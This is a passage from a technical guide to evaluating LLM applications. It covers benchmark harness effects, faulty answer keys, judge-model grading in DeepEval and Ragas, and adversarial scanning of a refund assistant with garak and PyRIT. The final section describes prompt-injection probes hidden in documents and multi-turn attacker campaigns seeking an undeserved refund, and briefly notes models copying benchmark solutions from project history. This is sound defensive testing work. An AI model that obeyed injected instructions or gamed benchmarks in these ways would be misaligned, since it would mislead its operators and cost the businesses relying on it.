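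Biderman and colleagues later isolated the effect of the prompt by comparing two prompt styles on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles below. In the first style, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness scores the text of each answer. In the second, the prompt also lists the lettered options, and the harness scores the letters. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% with the first style to 72.4% with the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%.

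The 95% interval for Mistral's 50.1% extends just under three points either way, far too narrow to include 72.4%. The interval correctly reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions, but it doesn't account for how the score might change with another prompt. Readers may easily assume that a narrow interval next to a benchmark score covers both.

The averaging method changes an MMLU score by several points, according to Biderman and colleagues. MMLU's official script averages over all questions, but some people average the 57 subject scores instead, which gives small subjects the same weight as large ones.

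The harness's default for all this is the procedure used by the people who train models, if they agree on one. Otherwise it uses any clear official version, and then common practice among evaluators. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a matter of power, since model developers rarely change their habits and many users will copy them. The policy makes new scores comparable with published ones, but it doesn't make the procedure a better test of the model.

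### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

By 2026 the most closely watched benchmarks had moved from exam questions to long tasks, which required more decisions in designing the harness. ARC-AGI-3, made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. Whoever designs the harness has to decide what the model remembers from one move to the next.

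On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to replace a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, which is called compaction.

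The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. The foundation's full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is 36 points when both harnesses run at "max" effort and 45 when both run at "high", so it comes from the harness rather than the effort setting. The foundation's policy is to run each configuration only once, so differences of a point or two within the right-hand column may be chance, and it is hard to tell whether the odd dip at low effort on the Standard harness is real.

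OpenAI had already complained about the foundation's harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

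OpenAI gains from using the more flattering harness, but its argument is good for customers who will use the model with those features switched on. The foundation also has a good argument, that a shared interface is the only way to compare companies on equal terms. The two harnesses measure different things, so it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

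### Faulty questions

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a harness marks the right answer as a failure every time, and the score looks as precise as any other.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard test of programming ability. Each task asks a model to fix a problem in a real software project, and automated tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, deliberately choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because of how the tasks were chosen, that percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

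The benchmark was also contaminated, meaning that tasks or their solutions had got into the models' training data. The two faults push scores in opposite directions but don't cancel out. If 30 of 100 tasks reject any correct solution except the one the original programmers wrote, a model that solves every task correctly but differently from those programmers scores 70%. A model that has memorised the original solutions can score 100%.

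OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but later in the year it audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some were too strict and others too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

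Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of very hard questions. Scores from before and after the correction come from different tests, even if both are labeled FrontierMath. The `version` line in the task file above lets readers tell such scores apart, provided that whoever corrects a question also raises the version number.

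Developers can look for such faults themselves, but not from scores alone, because a wrong answer key can lower a score just as a hard question does. The harness's `--log_samples` option saves the model's output for each question, and the best place to start reading is the questions that several strong models get wrong.

### What to publish with a score

Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to release the exact evaluation code, or at least the full prompts and a thorough description of the method. For a task like the one above, most of this takes little effort. The developer publishes the task file, the package version, and the exact name and version of the model, and says whether the score is `acc` or `acc_norm`. If the model wrote its answers, readers also need the filter and the generation settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For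 an agent, they need to know which tools it had and what the harness kept in its memory.

The release should also include the saved outputs, the number of runs and the standard error. Without the outputs, other people may be unable to recompute the score after correcting a faulty question if the company has withdrawn the model or never released it.

However, published questions end up in training data. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps its main test games private, though it publishes its testing code, model settings and replays of games. It concedes that even the private games may leak over time, since it has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. Keeping them private also means that outsiders who inspect the method cannot rerun the tests behind the 62.7% figure.

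Companies should also say when they change a published figure. The Next Web reports that after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a journalist at *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. A competing model's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Each change may have had a good reason, since settings and grading often shift until the last hours before a launch, but a reader of the final page would not know that the figures had changed.

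### Benchmarks and the refund assistant

The shoe shop would learn very little from an MMLU score, even a reproducible one. If the harness compared the probabilities of four letters, the model never wrote a sentence, and customers don't supply four options. MMLU also tests recall across 57 subjects, while the shop's assistant is given the refund policy and has to apply it to a pair of boots.

Small differences between models are even less useful to the shop. If changing the prompt style can add 22 points to one model's score and take 14 from another's, a three-point lead with the benchmark's prompt may well disappear with the shop's prompt. The developer can still reasonably use large differences in public scores to drop the weakest candidates before testing the rest.

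The harness can be more useful than its built-in benchmarks. The developer could write 100 questions about the refund policy, put the policy text into the prompt template and run the same task file on each remaining model. This would show with little work which models misread the 30-day rule, but the developer would still need to test the whole assistant to check how it handles refunds.

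## Application tests graded by a language model in DeepEval and Ragas

DeepEval and Ragas use judge models to grade an assistant's replies to customers. DeepEval covers most kinds of application, while Ragas concentrates on RAG. In *Top 5 LLM Evaluation Frameworks in 2026, Compared*, Ip reports that DeepEval had more than 8 million monthly downloads as of July 2026, the most of the five frameworks he compared. Ip's company makes DeepEval, and download counts include automated builds. The figure is evidence that DeepEval is widely used, but not that its grades are accurate.

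### A test of the refund policy

The file below tests one answer about the shop's policy. The function `assistant()` stands in for the shop's code and returns the reply as text.

```python
import pytest
from shop import assistant

from deepeval.metrics import GEval
from deepeval.test_case import SingleTurnParams, LLMTestCase
from deepeval.dataset import Golden, EvaluationDataset
from deepeval import assert_test

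dataset = EvaluationDataset(goldens=[
    Golden(
        input="My boots are too tight. I haven't worn them. Refund?",
        expected_output=(
            "Unworn goods qualify for a full refund "
            "within 30 days of delivery."
        ),
    ),
])

policy = GEval(
    name="Refund policy",
    evaluation_steps=[
        "Compare the deadline and conditions in both texts.",
        "Give a low grade if either one differs.",
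        "Ignore differences in wording and tone.",
    ],
    evaluation_params=[
        SingleTurnParams.ACTUAL_OUTPUT,
        SingleTurnParams.EXPECTED_OUTPUT,
    ],
    threshold=0.8,
)

@pytest.mark.parametrize("golden", dataset.goldens)
def test_policy(golden):
    case = LLMTestCase(
        input=golden.input,
        actual_output=assistant(golden.input),
        expected_output=golden.expected_output,
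    )
    assert_test(test_case=case, metrics=[policy])
```

Pytest, the standard Python test runner, calls `test_policy` once for each golden. The function gets a fresh reply from the assistant and puts it into a test case with the expected answer. The metric sends both texts to the judge model, which returns a score and a reason. If the score is below 0.8, `assert_test` raises an error and the test fails.

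The metric determines what a pass means. A sample test from LlamaIndex, which makes a toolkit for retrieval applications, uses the familiar question about shoes that don't fit. The test case includes the policy text, but its metric, `AnswerRelevancyMetric`, measures only whether the reply addresses the question. A reply that promised a refund within 60 days would be as relevant as one that gave the correct 30, so the test would probably pass both.

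### From a failed assertion to a release gate

The command `deepeval test run test_policy.py` runs the file and returns an error code if a test fails, which causes the CI service to mark the build as failed. DeepEval's *Unit Testing in CI/CD* supplies a GitHub Actions file that runs the command on every pull request and every push to the main branch. The tests triggered by a push run after the change is already in the main branch. To make the test a release gate, the developer must also set the repository to block pull requests from merging if their tests fail.

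DeepEval does not always fail the build when a test fails. Its other entry point, `evaluate()`, collects scores and never fails a build. Developers can also mark a test case or a metric as "flaky" if its result keeps changing between runs, and its failures then only produce a warning. This is convenient for a test of tone, but a refund-deadline test marked as flaky can no longer block a build. DeepEval's changelog, *2026* (2026), also records a fix in June that made the command forward every pytest error code. Teams with an older version should break a test on purpose and check that the build fails.

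If each test case has its own assertion, a single failure stops the release. When 200 cases each pass 99% of the time, independently of one another, all of them pass in only 13% of runs (0.99^200). For less critical cases, the developer can instead require a minimum pass rate by running them through `evaluate()` and adding a few lines of code that fail the build if too few pass.

DeepEval needs no judge for some checks. Its `ToolPermissionMetric`, added in July, compares the tools an agent called with a list of permitted ones and gives the same result every time. It would catch the refund assistant calling a function that deletes orders, but not issuing an $800 refund through the permitted tool.

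### G-Eval's weighted grade

The `GEval` metric in the test follows a 2023 research method of the same name. In the original method, the developer writes a criterion in plain language and the judge model turns it into a list of evaluation steps. The judge then reads the steps and the texts and fills in a grade.

A judge that can give only whole grades will give many replies the same one. G-Eval gets a finer score from the probabilities that the judge model assigns to each possible grade at the moment it writes one:

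score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the possible grades and p(s) is the probability of each. In an example from Bhayani's *G-Eval, Explained*, a judge assigns a probability of 55% to a grade of 4 and 45% to a grade of 5, so the score is 4.45.

The weighting can change the result of a test. Suppose the shop's judge grades from 0 to 10 and assigns a probability of 55% to an 8 and 45% to a 7. The most likely grade is 8, which would just reach the threshold of 0.8. But the weighted grade is 7.55, or 0.755 on DeepEval's scale from 0 to 1, so the reply fails.

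The weights are the model's probabilities of writing each number. They may not match the chance that a person would give that grade, and the model can be wrong even when it gives an 8 a probability of 99%.

### How the current package computes it

DeepEval's documentation page for the G-Eval metric explains the method using grades from 1 to 5, but the metric's rubrics run from 0 to 10. The default judge is OpenAI's gpt-5.4, and the default threshold is 0.5, equivalent to 5 on the rubric scale. In the page's sample rubric, grades from 3 to 6 mean "mostly correct". A reply graded 5 or 6 would therefore pass, even though a mostly correct reply about a refund can still give the wrong deadline.

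The package can compute the weighted score only if the model's provider releases token probabilities. According to Galileo's *G-Eval Explained for Chain-of-Thought LLM Evaluation*, OpenAI and Google release them for up to 20 candidate tokens, but Anthropic does not release them for Claude. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the weighting as optional for this reason. In July, DeepEval's maintainers added a warning against using the gpt-5 models that lack token probabilities as G-Eval judges.

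Without probabilities, a judge can supply only the plain grade. If every score in a large test set is an exact tenth (0.7, 0.8, 0.9), the probabilities were probably missing. The G-Eval paper estimates them by asking the judge for each grade 20 times and using the share of each answer as its probability. For 200 test cases, this takes 4,000 calls instead of 200, which is a lot for a test that runs after every code change.

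Two faults in the weighting lasted well into 2026. The judge's response can contain the same number twice, for example if it mentions that the boots arrived 8 days ago and then gives a grade of 8. Before version 4.1.10, released in August, the package could take the probabilities from the wrong 8. Some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", and the package did not weight such grades correctly until version 4.3.3 in November.

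DeepEval also had a fault in its cache, which stores earlier scores to avoid paying for the same judgement twice. Until version 4.3.4, it ignored the rubric when looking for a match, so a developer who tightened the rubric could get back scores from the old, laxer one. An upgrade can therefore change a score even if the assistant is the same. Developers should re-grade old replies with the new package before comparing results across versions.

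### Claims and sources in Ragas

Ragas' faithfulness metric measures how much of a reply the retrieved text supports. A judge model first splits the reply into separate claims, then checks each one against the text. The score is

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the shop's search step retrieves this paragraph: "Customers may return unworn goods within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. Return postage is free." The assistant's reply makes four claims:

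| Claim in the reply | Does the retrieved text support it? |
|---|---|
| You can return unworn boots within 30 days of delivery | Yes |
| You will get all your money back | Yes |
| Return postage is free | Yes |
| The money will arrive within two working days | No, the text gives no date |

Three of the four claims have support, so the score is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The unsupported claim is a payment date that the assistant invented, which is a real fault because a customer may rely on it.

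The score gives every claim the same weight. If the assistant added six more true sentences about returns, the score would rise to 0.9 even though the invented date remained. The score also depends on how the judge divides the reply into claims. A judge that treated the 30-day limit and the full refund as one claim would give the original reply 2 / 3, or 0.67. The developer should therefore read the list of unsupported claims, which is more informative than the score.

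DeepEval's faithfulness metric can give a different score because, by default, it penalises only claims that the retrieved text contradicts. The text doesn't mention a payment date, so the reply above would score 1.0 unless the developer switched on `penalize_ambiguous_claims`. Anyone reporting a faithfulness score should therefore name the package.

Developers can also run Ragas' metrics through DeepEval. Until November, DeepEval's versions of these metrics used gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge by default. That model was years out of date, so a team that relied on the default may have graded its assistant with a much weaker model.

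### A faithful reply to the wrong policy

Now suppose the shop used to allow only 14 days for returns, and the old policy is still in the search index. The search step retrieves the old paragraph, and the assistant tells a customer who received her boots 20 days ago that she is too late, so she loses a refund she was owed. Faithfulness is still 1.0 because every claim in the reply matches the retrieved text.

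A better judge model would give the same score, because the judge checks the reply only against the retrieved text, which supports it. The `policy` test above would catch the error because its expected answer contains the 30-day limit, but only if someone updates the goldens whenever the policy changes. If the shop extended the limit to 60 days without updating the goldens, the test would fail correct replies and pass outdated ones.

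Ragas also has metrics for the search step, including context recall, which measures whether the retrieved text contains the information needed for the right answer. If recall were low and faithfulness high, the developer would look for the problem in the search index. In this case, the simplest fix is a script that deletes expired policy documents from the index, which requires no metric.

### How closely judges agree with people

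G-Eval agreed only moderately with human raters in the research behind the method, though its documentation claims "human-like accuracy". Vongthongsri, in *G-Eval Simply Explained*, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.514 between G-Eval's scores and human ratings of text summaries. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. G-Eval beat the other automatic measures in the study, but it still ranked many summaries differently from the human raters. The result also comes from a 2023 judge grading summaries of news articles, so the shop can't use it to estimate how often gpt-5.4 will miss a wrong refund deadline.

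For a pass/fail test, the percentage of replies on which the judge and a person agree can mislead when most replies are good. Suppose 9.3% of the shop's replies are bad. A judge that passed everything would agree with people on 90.7% of replies but catch no bad ones. A judge that caught 80% of the bad replies and passed 95% of the good ones would agree on 93.6%, only three points more. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be 0 for the first judge and about 0.66 for the second, so it separates them much better.

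Vongthongsri, a co-founder of the company behind DeepEval, acknowledges that language models acting as judges tend to favour long answers and their own writing. He cites research in which GPT-4 and Claude-v1 favoured their own responses by 10% to 25%. Both models date from 2023, so these figures may not hold for newer ones.

He argues that this self-preference has little practical effect, because the same judge grades every output and the scores remain comparable. That is reasonable if the shop is comparing two prompts for the same model. But if the shop is deciding whether to replace an OpenAI model with another company's, and the judge is also from OpenAI, the bias favours the OpenAI model. Even without a comparison, the bias can push replies over a fixed threshold.

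The developer can try to counter length bias by telling the judge in the criteria to ignore or penalise extra words. To test whether this works, the developer can add two polite sentences with no new facts to each of 50 saved replies and grade them again. If the average score rises, the judge is rewarding length.

The order of two replies can affect which one a judge picks as better. The developer should run each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picks the same reply both times in 80 of 100 pairs, the other 20 verdicts depended on position or chance, and the developer should count them as ties.

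Grades also vary between runs. A metric with only a criterion adds to this variation because the judge writes new evaluation steps each time. DeepEval therefore recommends fixed steps, which the test above uses. Even with fixed steps, a reply near the threshold can pass on one run and fail on the next. If ten correct replies each have a 20% chance of failing on a given run, at least one will fail in 89% of runs (1 − 0.8^10).

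Grading each reply three times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the 20% to about 10% if the errors are independent. It wouldn't help if the judge consistently misapplied the rule on worn shoes, because all three verdicts would be wrong. To measure the judge's instability separately from the assistant's, the developer should grade the same saved reply several times.

### Correcting a known error rate

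If the developer knows how often the judge is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct the total. The calculation needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. The judge flags some bad replies correctly and some good ones by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

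Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the shop's replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Then

true rate = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

In 1,000 replies, that means about 93 bad ones. The judge flags 75 of them and misses 19 (figures are rounded). It also flags 45 good replies, for a total of 120 flags. The correction gives the developer a better estimate of how many replies are bad, but it can't identify the 19 that the judge missed.

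Estimating the two error rates requires human labels. Suppose staff label a random sample of 400 replies and find 40 bad ones, of which the judge flagged 32, and 360 good ones, of which it passed 342. These results give the 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity above, but with so few labels the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 97%. The corrected rate would then range from 5.8% to 11.5%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two figures. The range is this wide because, when good replies are common, even a small error in specificity changes the corrected rate a lot.

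Labelling 100 flagged replies and 100 passed ones saves work, but the raw counts overstate sensitivity. In the shop's case, about 62 of the flagged replies and about 2 of the passed ones would really be bad. Dividing 62 by 64 gives a sensitivity of 97%, far above the true 80%, because the sample contains far too few of the passed replies, where the missed errors are. The developer can correct for this by weighting each group by its real size, 120 flagged and 880 passed, but the estimate then depends heavily on the two bad replies in the passed group.

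The formula can give a negative failure rate. If the judge flagged only 3% of replies, the corrected rate would be −2.7%, because a judge with 95% specificity should flag about 5% even if every reply is good. The result could be chance, but the judge may also be behaving differently than it did on the labelled sample. The developer should label some new replies before reporting a failure rate of zero.

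### Why use a judge at all

The main argument for judge models is that they save work. A person who needs one minute per reply would take over three hours to grade 200 replies, and the shop may want to run the test several times a day. A judge can cover far more questions than a support team has time to read. It can also handle free wording, unlike a search for fixed words.

The objection is that the shop now relies on two unreliable language models instead of one. If both misread the rule on gifts in the same way, the assistant will give wrong answers and the judge will approve them. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that a reply is correct, especially if they come from the same company.

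Calibration, which means comparing the judge's scores with human labels and adjusting for the difference, partly addresses this objection. It would reveal a shared mistake about gifts if the labelled sample contained enough questions about them. It also helps the developer choose a threshold. If people reject most replies that score between 0.7 and 0.8, the threshold should be at least 0.8.

The correction treats people's labels as the truth, but people make mistakes too. If two staff members disagree about whether a vague reply misled the customer, the shop needs a clearer rule before it can measure the judge's accuracy. If the labellers used an outdated copy of the policy, the judge would score very well for approving outdated replies.

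The judge's measured error rates become less reliable as the developer improves the assistant. Suppose the developer fixes the causes of all 75 bad replies that the judge caught among the 1,000. The 19 bad replies that remain are the ones it missed, and it will probably miss them again. Its sensitivity to the remaining errors is then close to zero, but the developer is still using the earlier measurement of 80%. On the next run, the judge would flag about 49 good replies by mistake, and the formula would give a failure rate of roughly zero when the true rate is 1.9%. The developer needs new human labels after each major round of fixes, mostly for replies that the judge passed.

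## Automated adversarial testing with garak and PyRIT

Most of the test cases so far are questions that an honest customer might ask. garak and PyRIT send the assistant messages designed to make it fail. garak is a scanner that a developer can point at a target and leave running, while PyRIT is mainly a library from which a security team builds its own attacks. Their components correspond fairly closely:

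| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the system under test | Generator | Target |
| Supplying the attack | Probe | Stored prompts or an attacker model with a goal |
| Changing the form of a prompt | Buff | Converter |
| Judging the reply | Detector | Scorer |
| Keeping the record | Report file and hit log | Memory |

### Probes and detectors in garak

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design modelled on Nmap, a program that sends packets to computers on a network and analyses the responses. A garak generator can be anything that returns text for an input, such as a bare model, a Python function or the web address of a finished application. Each probe looks for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts. A detector then labels each reply as a hit, meaning the attack succeeded, or a pass. Every probe comes with recommended detectors,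 so a developer can run a scan without choosing detectors.

Most probes send stored prompts in a fixed order, which makes scans easy to repeat, but these general-purpose prompts won't cover the shop's refund rules. A few probes generate new prompts based on the target's replies. One of these, which NVIDIA still labels a prototype, uses a small model trained on conversations in which other models had produced toxic language.

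Derczynski and colleagues wrote garak for security staff, many of whom have never trained a model. They suggest using it during development, on deployed systems and in independent evaluations. They advise always getting the owner's permission, because a scan can affect a live system. The shop's developer would run it against a private test copy of the assistant before release and again after changing the model.

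### Multi-turn campaigns in PyRIT

Suppose someone at the shop wants to know whether a persistent customer can get a refund on boots delivered 45 days ago. In PyRIT, she gives an attacker model the goal of getting that refund, and the model writes the first message. A converter can change the message's form, for instance by translating it if the shop has customers in several countries. The target component sends the message to the staging copy, and a scorer judges the reply. If the attack hasn't succeeded, the attacker model reads the reply and writes another message. The loop ends when the scorer reports a success or the conversation reaches a limit, and PyRIT saves the whole exchange.

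The scorer therefore also decides whether the conversation continues, as Brokman, Hofman and colleagues point out in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024). This makes its mistakes harder to correct. A developer can use a better detector to relabel a stored reply that a garak detector mislabelled. But if a PyRIT scorer wrongly reports success in the third message, the conversation stops there, and relabelling cannot show whether the fifth message would have worked.

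Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024 for security professionals and machine learning engineers. Its own AI red team had been testing products entirely by hand. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), PyRIT let the team cover more kinds of attack and repeat them often enough to estimate how likely a failure was. Microsoft says the current version also has a command-line scanner for repeatable assessments and a browser interface for reviewing results. PyRIT therefore overlaps with garak more than it used to.

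A small shop would probably start with garak because it comes with ready-made probes. PyRIT takes more work, but the developer can use it to test for the specific failure that would cost the shop money.

### One scan of the refund assistant

The developer writes a short configuration file with the staging copy's address and selects garak's "latent injection" probes, which hide instructions inside a document. In the staging copy, the refund function records calls without issuing refunds.

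garak sends a prompt and saves the reply in its report file. The detector then searches the reply for the text that the hidden instruction asked for. If it finds that text, garak adds the prompt and reply to the hit log. After the last prompt, garak counts the passes and the scored replies and computes the attack success rate. In this invented scan, 47 of 1,000 replies are hits, so the HTML report shows 4.7%.

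The report also grades the result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), as garak's *Reporting* explains. One grade is based on the rate itself and another on how the target compares with a reference set of recently tested models. When garak combines several results into one grade, it uses the lowest, so good results can't make up for a serious failure.

This scan sends garak's prompts to the assistant as customer messages, so it doesn't test for injections in the policy document that the assistant retrieves. To test that route, the developer has to add a document with a harmless test instruction to the staging copy's search index and then ask an ordinary question.

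The detector also reads only the reply, so it would miss a refund that the assistant made without mentioning it. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not address problems in the wider system, such as poor access controls. In PyRIT, the developer could write a scorer that checks the recorded refund calls, much as the Inspect scorer checked the order file.

### Attack success rate

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define the rate in a way that makes its inputs explicit:

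attack success rate = (E(x₁, y₁) + E(x₂, y₂) + … + E(x_N, y_N)) / N

Here x is a prompt, y is the target's reply, E is the detector's label (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), and N is the number of attempts. Changing the prompts or the detector can therefore change the rate even if the model stays the same.

Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. Their results for jailbreak prompts show how far apart the reported rates can be:

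| Scanner | Prompts | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval (Meta) | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

The margins, which reflect labelling errors, are too small to explain the gap between 55% and 9%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the prompts. The same model could look much weaker if tested only with garak than if tested only with PyRIT. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* argues that many claims about which system is safer are flawed because they compare success rates that don't measure the same thing.

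The number of tries matters as well. Suppose garak sends one prompt five times and the attack works once. The ordinary success rate is 20%, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. garak therefore also reports hit@k, which works like Inspect's `pass_at_k` but counts successful attacks. For a prompt with n replies, of which c are hits,

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages these values over all the prompts.

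The average can differ between targets that have the same ordinary rate. Suppose a scan sends 100 prompts ten times each to two targets. On the first, ten prompts always work and 90 never do. On the second, every prompt works once in ten tries. The ordinary rate is 10% for both, but hit@10 is 10% for the first target and 100% for the second, because every prompt gets through within ten tries.

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries and is run 392 times. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 98% (1 − 0.99^392). Researchers could honestly report the attack's success rate as either 1% or 98%, depending on whether they count each try or the whole series as one attempt.

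Multi-turn campaigns have the same ambiguity. Suppose PyRIT holds 20 conversations with the refund assistant. Four succeed after five messages each, and the other 16 fail after ten. The success rate is 20% per conversation but about 2% per message (4 / 180). The rate per conversation is more useful to the shop, because an undeserved refund costs the same no matter how many messages it took.

### Twenty successes reported as 47

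Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 attempts in the shop's scan really succeeded. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%, so it produces

true hits = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false hits = 980 × 0.03 ≈ 29

The report shows about 47 successes, of which 18 are real. The reported attack success rate is 4.7%, while the true rate is 2.0%, even though the detector labels about 97% of the replies correctly. False hits outnumber real ones because real successes are rare, as in the earlier example of a month's customer messages.

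The developer could read the 47 entries in the hit log and remove the false ones in perhaps an hour. This wouldn't reveal the two successes that the detector missed, which are among the 953 passes. The developer could also read a random sample of 100 passes, but it would most likely contain neither.

garak also prints a 95% confidence interval when there are at least 30 results. It uses the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results to see how much the rate varies. If garak has measured the detector's error rates, it includes them in the calculation, but otherwise it assumes a perfect detector. In the shop's case, that assumption gives an interval of about 3.4% to 6.0%, which excludes the true rate. Applying the correction from the section on DeepEval gives

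(0.047 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 2.0%

with an interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.5%, if the two error rates are known exactly.

False positives distort hit@k even more. If garak sends a prompt ten times and the assistant refuses every time, a detector with a 3% false positive rate still has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.97^10) of reporting at least one hit, assuming its errors are independent. A high hit@10 may therefore reflect detector errors rather than a persistent attacker's chance of success.

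### Measured labelling errors

Brokman and colleagues believed they were the first to measure these errors across several scanners. They labelled 1,045 replies by hand, leaving out ambiguous ones, and compared their labels with the scanners'. In the worst case, garak was wrong about 37% of the time when detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's scorers, which use a language model, were the most reliable overall, but only 45 multi-turn conversations had labels.

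The scanners made different kinds of mistakes. Some detectors that searched for fixed words missed the context or failed because of a punctuation mark. One judge model identified both a refusal and the harmful answer in a reply but classified the whole reply as a refusal.

These figures are for garak 0.9 and a development version of PyRIT 0.2, so they are out of date. Garak had reached 0.17.1 by October 2026. Agent Security Index compares newer versions of both tools, but it lists features and release dates and has no laboratory results.

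Erez and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2024 comparison, tested garak 0.13.2 again in 2026. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models and labelled them with both garak's default detectors and a judge model, Grok-4.1. The detectors and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. The researchers estimated that the choice of evaluator could shift a category's success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

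To decide which labels were better, they used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. The defaults agreed with it on 72% of replies in the 22 disputed categories, and Grok-4.1 on 89%. The results varied widely between categories:

| Attack category | garak's default detectors | Grok-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Writing malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
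| Direct prompt injection | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Repeating training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The detector and the reference model probably used nearly opposite definitions of success in the first row. Random labelling would match the reference about half the time, so careless labelling can't easily explain 2% agreement. GPT-5.2 applied one general rubric to every category, so some of the measured errors may reflect different criteria for what the probe was testing.

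The reference may also favour other language models, which could judge replies similarly. Erez and colleagues checked it against human labels for 200 replies and found 93% agreement, but the labels all came from one person, the paper's first author.

The fourth row is the most relevant to the shop, and there the judge model is only two points better than the default detector. Hidden-instruction prompts are also long and used almost half of the judge's input tokens. Using the judge for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14. Replacing only the few worst detectors added 15 cents and raised overall accuracy from 72% to about 82%. The shop could reasonably keep the default detector for hidden instructions and spend the money on probes whose detectors do badly.

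garak now publishes precision, recall and F1 for some of its detectors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* rates any detector above 0.8 as "excellent". Some of the labels behind these scores come from language models, and not every detector has a score.

Even an accurate F1 score can mislead, because it depends on how common successful attacks are, as precision does. The detector in the worked case would score 0.93 ("excellent") on a test set with 500 successes and 500 failures. With the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 is 0.53 ("moderate") on the shop's scan, which has 20 successes and 980 failures.

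### What a clean scan leaves open

Suppose a later scan of 1,000 attempts finds no hits, and a careful reader confirms that none succeeded. The calculation used earlier for 300 test requests would put the true success rate below about 0.3%, but only if the attempts were a random sample of real attacks. Attackers can read garak's open-source code, see which prompts the shop has probably tested, and write different ones.

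Derczynski and colleagues say that nobody can list all the weaknesses of even one model, so garak cannot fully assess a model's security. They also call it "pointless" to treat the results as a benchmark. When they wrote, garak's probes were only in English, so a clean result would have been weak evidence that a model handled Spanish messages safely. Published prompts also become less useful as companies train their models to refuse them, because a model that refuses a known attack may still be vulnerable to a new one.

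A small PyRIT campaign provides even weaker evidence. If none of 20 conversations succeeds, the success rate for that kind of conversation could still be as high as 14%.

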